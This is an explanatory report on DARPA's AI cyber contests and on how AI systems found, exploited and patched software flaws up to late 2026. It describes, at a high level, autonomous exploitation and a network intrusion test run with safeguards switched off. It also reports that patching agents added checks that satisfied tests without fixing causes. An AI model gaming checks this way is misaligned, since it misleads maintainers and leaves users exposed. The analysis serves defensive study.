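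In August 2025, DARPA reported 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java. The 2026 analysis lists 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, in ten projects. Every finalist found at least one real flaw. The maintainers of one project independently found and fixed one of the C flaws at about the same time.

DARPA's average cost of about $152 per "competition task" seems to include many repeats. DARPA compared that figure with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney defined a task as a successful PoV, patch, report verdict or bundle. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 per task implies about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. Lacrosse's 1,200 PoVs for one flaw may account for about half of the 2,360.

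The $359,000 spent in the final works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 distinct planted flaws that the teams patched. This is the better measure of the final's cost per repaired flaw, but it overstates what a user would pay because seven systems were doing the same work. Atlantis cost about $3,300 per correct patch and RoboDuck about $1,600. None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems.

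### Simpler tools on the same flaws

Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on the 63 planted flaws to see how much the finalists' elaborate designs had added. They ran an ordinary fuzzer three times on each vulnerable harness, for up to six hours a run. It found 34 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often must follow stricter formats.

Six of the finalists' systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Together they found 22 such flaws, 15 of them in delta scans, where a model could analyze the code change to identify the flaw it introduced. Triggering some of the flaws required a valid PDF with a particular kind of embedded form, while others required text that became dangerous only after decoding. The analysis attributes most of this advantage to LLMs, since three of the successful systems were mostly basic fuzzing with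 LLMs added. Nobody has tested this by rerunning the systems without the LLMs.

For patching, the researchers used an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, one of the simpler patching agents from Atlantis. Claude Code correctly patched 33 flaws and MultiRetrieval 31. Claude Code's model fees were just $120, but the researchers gave it a large head start by supplying a working PoV and a crash report for every flaw.

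Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied these basic tools reliably could have finished in the top three. That is plausible, given how many finalists' systems broke down. But reliability was the hard part, and the laboratory tests left out the disk limits, scheduling and overlapping deadlines that had caused the breakdowns.

In the tests, Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but expert reviewers rejected 20 of them (38%). They also rejected 26 of the 57 MultiRetrieval patches that passed (46%). One rejected patch stopped a crash in the image library libavif but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program would have used more and more of it. For infinite loops, the agents often limited the number of repetitions without fixing the cause.

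Atlantis and Buttercup were among the more accurate finalists, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. These figures are only roughly comparable with the laboratory figures, because the finalists filtered their patches before submitting them and the laboratory figures count flaws rather than individual patches. Shellphish submitted only 11 patches, but none were wrong, perhaps because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submission. The finalists and both laboratory agents all failed to fix seven Java flaws. Four of these were infinite loops, which leave little trace of where the program went wrong.

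## Have the leaders' claims about AI in cyber defence held up?

Mike Walker was right that machines could find and repair software flaws at scale, but doing it on ordinary software took large language models, which came after his contest. Andrew Carney spoke too soon in 2025 when he told defenders that the AIxCC systems were ready to use. DARPA hoped both contests would help remove the attacker's advantage, but by December 2026 it was still unclear whether automation would do that.

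### Machines can do the work, and people cannot keep up

Walker made stronger claims as the contest progressed. In 2015, he expected the first systems to lose to expert analysts and wrote only that such technology "may someday overturn today's attacker-dominated status quo". On the night of the 2016 final, DARPA quoted him as saying that the contest had given "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". He compared this modest start to the Wright brothers' first flight, which covered only a short distance.

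The final succeeded as a proof of principle, which is a modest standard. The programs were artificially simple, and Mayhem came last against human teams that same week, but Walker had predicted as much.

He and David Brumley also argued that defenders had no choice. DARPA's announcement of the result described bug hunting as "effectively artisanal" and cited an estimate that serious flaws went ten months, on average, before anyone found and patched them. Brumley pointed to an automated analysis of 37,391 programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, that found 13,875 bugs, or more than one for every three programs. Many of those bugs would be useless to an attacker, but someone has to check each one to find out which.

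Dave Aitel, founder of the security company Immunity, watched the same final and saw no breakthrough. He took the nearly level scores as a sign that every team had much the same technology and that fuzzing had found most of the bugs. Only Mayhem and Mechanical Phish had solved some of the medium-difficulty problems, which were simplified versions of famous old bugs. Aitel suspected that these methods could not handle much more complexity.

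The argument from the scores was weak because the scoring rule rewarded even idle machines. Aitel's claim about the methods was better supported. By Brumley's own count, fuzzing made the final discovery in two thirds of Mayhem's finds. Nine years later, Team Atlanta still included a component in Atlantis that combined fuzzing with a form of symbolic execution, but it produced only 1.7% of the system's results, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

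LLMs got past the limit by reading the code instead of solving equations for every branch. They probably account for most of the 22 flaws that the teams' systems found in the AIxCC final and an ordinary fuzzer missed. By 2026, models were finding far more flaws. TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. So Walker was right about where the field could go, though Aitel was probably right about the tools of 2016.

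### AI can secure the open-source code everyone depends on

Perri Adams set AIxCC a harder goal than proving that the idea could work. When Adams presented the contest on DARPA's podcast in October 2023, the agency described the goal as systems that "automatically find and correctly fix" flaws in the code that daily life depends on. Adams appeared with Omkhar Arasratnam, who ran the Open Source Security Foundation, and Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security.

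Discovery of vulnerabilities has since far outpaced correct fixes. In 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, showed a chart of how many CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) each release fixed. The figure had been around 500 for several years, and TechSpot put it at nearly 2,000 after the surge in AI-assisted discovery. This is partly good news, because the maintainers were fixing about four times as many flaws as before. But they were also "completely overwhelmed", in words quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

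Linux has more help than most projects. Chin and colleagues report that curl, a data transfer tool built into a vast range of products, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports swamped its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, which processes video, objected to valid bug reports that Google had sent without patches, calling them "CVE slop".

Maintainers still have work to do after they throw out the junk reports. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026), who works on the Gentoo version of Linux, writes that a maintainer must decide how serious each remaining report is, whether the suggested fix is valid and whether it breaks anything else. Górny adds that the flaw may already have a CVE with an absurdly high severity score. Security scanners then show every user a warning until the project ships a fix, whatever the maintainer thinks of the bug. Górny also worries that patching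 at this pace may be making things worse.

Carney warned in 2024 that tools that only find flaws add to maintainers' workload. That claim has held up better than any other the contests' leaders made, and it was why the AIxCC final rewarded patches more than proofs of vulnerability.

Two projects in 2026 dealt with the problem by filtering AI findings before they reached maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. Each project received about 16 on average, few enough for a small team to read.

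The other project involved Trail of Bits, an AIxCC finalist. In June 2026, OpenAI announced an effort to repair open-source software with its models, and Trail of Bits supplied the reviewers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that Trail of Bits engineers checked every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it, because even the best models produced "a high volume of false positives". The engineers reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates, reassessed the severity and wrote patches in the form each project preferred. A year earlier, Trail of Bits had built Buttercup to do the whole job without people. AI is helping to secure open-source code, but so far the arrangements that maintainers find acceptable include skilled people doing work that the contests left to machines.

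### The tools are ready to use

On stage at DEF CON in August 2025, Carney told developers and maintainers that the finalists' systems were "yours to use right now" and that there was "no excuse" not to use this kind of automation. In the podcast episode DARPA released the next month, Kathleen Fisher said people could simply download the systems and start fixing their software.

Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, was more careful. He asked how the agency could help small teams turn their systems into products and get them into critical infrastructure. Part of his answer was an extra $1.4 million in prizes for adoption. DARPA planned to pay each finalist up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000, as the teams used their systems on infrastructure software. The agency probably would not have offered this money if it had expected the published code to spread without help.

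Chin and colleagues examined the code of all seven systems and concluded in March 2026 that they were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". The main obstacle was that every team had written its system for the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers shut down after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage there. Each team had also built its own tools for tracking model spending and testing patches, and had integrated them so tightly with the rest of its system that nobody could, for example, combine Atlantis's fuzzer with Buttercup's patcher without rewriting one of them.

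"Largely unusable" is a little harsh. The same analysis lists standalone versions of three systems, Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, and a guide to running Shellphish's system locally. Trail of Bits had a laptop version of Buttercup available by the time of Carney's speech. The researchers, who included Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, were also offering their own remedy, which may have given them a reason to stress the problem. But Kim's involvement also gives the criticism some weight, because it applied to the system they knew best, Team Atlanta's winning entry, which was one of the three with no local option.

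Their remedy, OSS-CRS, is a framework that runs parts of these systems on a single computer and lets them exchange inputs and patches. Moving three of Atlantis's bug finders into it took a little over eight person-days. The group also wrote a new tool around an LLM agent to repair bugs, and added it to the framework in about a day.

Chin and colleagues then tried the transplanted bug finders on eight open-source projects, ranging from 3,000 to nearly two million lines of code. Each project got up to 24 hours on half of a 32-core machine and up to $50 in model fees. The system found ten previously unreported bugs, three of them high-severity. When the team wrote up the results, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one, and not yet responded about the other six.

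Ten bugs for at most about $400 in model fees is a good return, particularly as some of these projects had already been fuzzed for years. This suggests that Carney was right about the techniques but wrong about the packaging. But the researchers had to review every patch before sending it, and the framework accepts only projects in the OSS-Fuzz format with at least one harness already written.

The second limit matters for hospitals. Jennifer Roberts, who heads the ARPA-H office that backed AIxCC, said in the podcast that the results could help make ransomware attacks across hospitals "a thing of the past". She also said that the variety of medical devices made health care a harder problem. OSS-CRS can check an open-source library inside an infusion pump if the library is in the right format, but checking the manufacturer's own code would first require a good deal of preparation.

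### Automation will favour the defender

Walker said in 2016 that he was confident the contest would "speed the day" when attackers lost their inherent advantage. Michael Brown, who led Trail of Bits' team, explained in the 2025 podcast that attackers have this advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders must protect everything all the time. He believed AI gave defenders the scale to do that, and said AIxCC had finally delivered on that promise.

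The best evidence for this view so far comes from the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes what is effectively a cyber reasoning system, though it doesn't use that term. The system searched for privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with a limited account take full control of a computer. In one run it validated 948 of them and generated patches, for $1.2 million in model fees.

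Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the steps in between. The system began with 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated machines, a check that weeds out false alarms much as a PoV did in AIxCC. It built 1,169 working exploits, and these came down to 948 distinct flaws once the analysis had grouped the variants. OpenAI had done a similar run in July with an older model:

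| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unreleased cyber model |
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Total cost | $513,690 | $1.21 million |
| Average cost per flaw | about $3,100 | $1,279 |

The cost per flaw fell by more than half in three months. At that price, a large company or a government could afford to search repeatedly for flaws in the software it relies on.

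But the comparison should also worry defenders, because the October run found more than five times as many such flaws in Linux as the July run, even after three more months of repairs to the kernel. A stronger model evidently finds flaws that a weaker one misses, so a defender who had fixed everything from the July run would still have had most of the work to do. The number of flaws must be finite, so defenders could in principle fix them all, but these figures don't indicate how many remain.

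A generated patch also protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and users install it. When the ten days of running and analysis ended, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the flaws, another 43 fixes were in preparation, and developers were discussing 299 flaws in public. These figures include other Linux developers' independent work, so they do not show how many of OpenAI's patches the maintainers accepted. They also do not mean that maintainers rejected the rest, since ten days is a short time. OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious, but its researchers were still reviewing results before passing them on.

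The evidence on the quality of such patches is less encouraging. 1Password, a security vendor, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws, including one in Chrome and one in the Linux kernel. All six had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet define a successful patch as one that closes every known route of attack and changes nothing else by mistake. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

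The test was harsh in several ways. The researchers picked flaws whose official repairs were complicated, and in some runs they deliberately gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, which a careful engineer would try to avoid. The two models also did most of the grading, with people called in when they disagreed. OpenAI's October model is newer than either. Still, the failures resemble those in the AIxCC follow-up study, where human experts rejected 38% of the Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check. If one in ten of the 948 Linux patches had a hidden defect, maintainers would need to catch about 95 faulty patches.

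Attackers don't have to wait for a review before using an exploit, and they lose little if it fails. A published fix can even help them. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a case from August, when Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the OCaml programming language, posted a proposed fix in public. Minutes later, the logs of Madhavapeddy's own web server showed strangers probing for exactly that flaw. Madhavapeddy then found that AI agents could rediscover it from a rough description alone. Projects have traditionally kept a flaw secret while they prepare a fix and warn their users, but this gives them little extra time if attackers can find the flaw from a rumour.

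For a short while, AI models seemed more useful to defenders than to attackers. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The model produced a working exploit for flaws it had found in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts. A month after that statement, Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times.

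The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured how far models can get in attacking a whole network. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that took five months to build, with good security practices and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI used for its July run on Linux, failed every time.

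*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had needed 42.6 hours and $429. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said they had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

The result does not predict what would happen to a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. The median run took 15 hours, which would give an alert team time to notice and respond. But many organisations have no such team, and hospitals and small utilities, which AIxCC was supposed to help, are among the least likely to have one.

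On this evidence, automation has made both sides much faster, but defenders are held back because they still depend on people to review patches, release them and install them. Their clearest advantage at the end of 2026 was early access to strong models. Kovacs (2026) noted in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that OpenAI had kept its model for hunting Linux flaws to itself. The public versions of OpenAI's other models came with safeguards. Defenders will keep this advantage only until attackers can get a similarly strong model without safeguards, and the months between GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes suggest that defenders should not count on that taking long.
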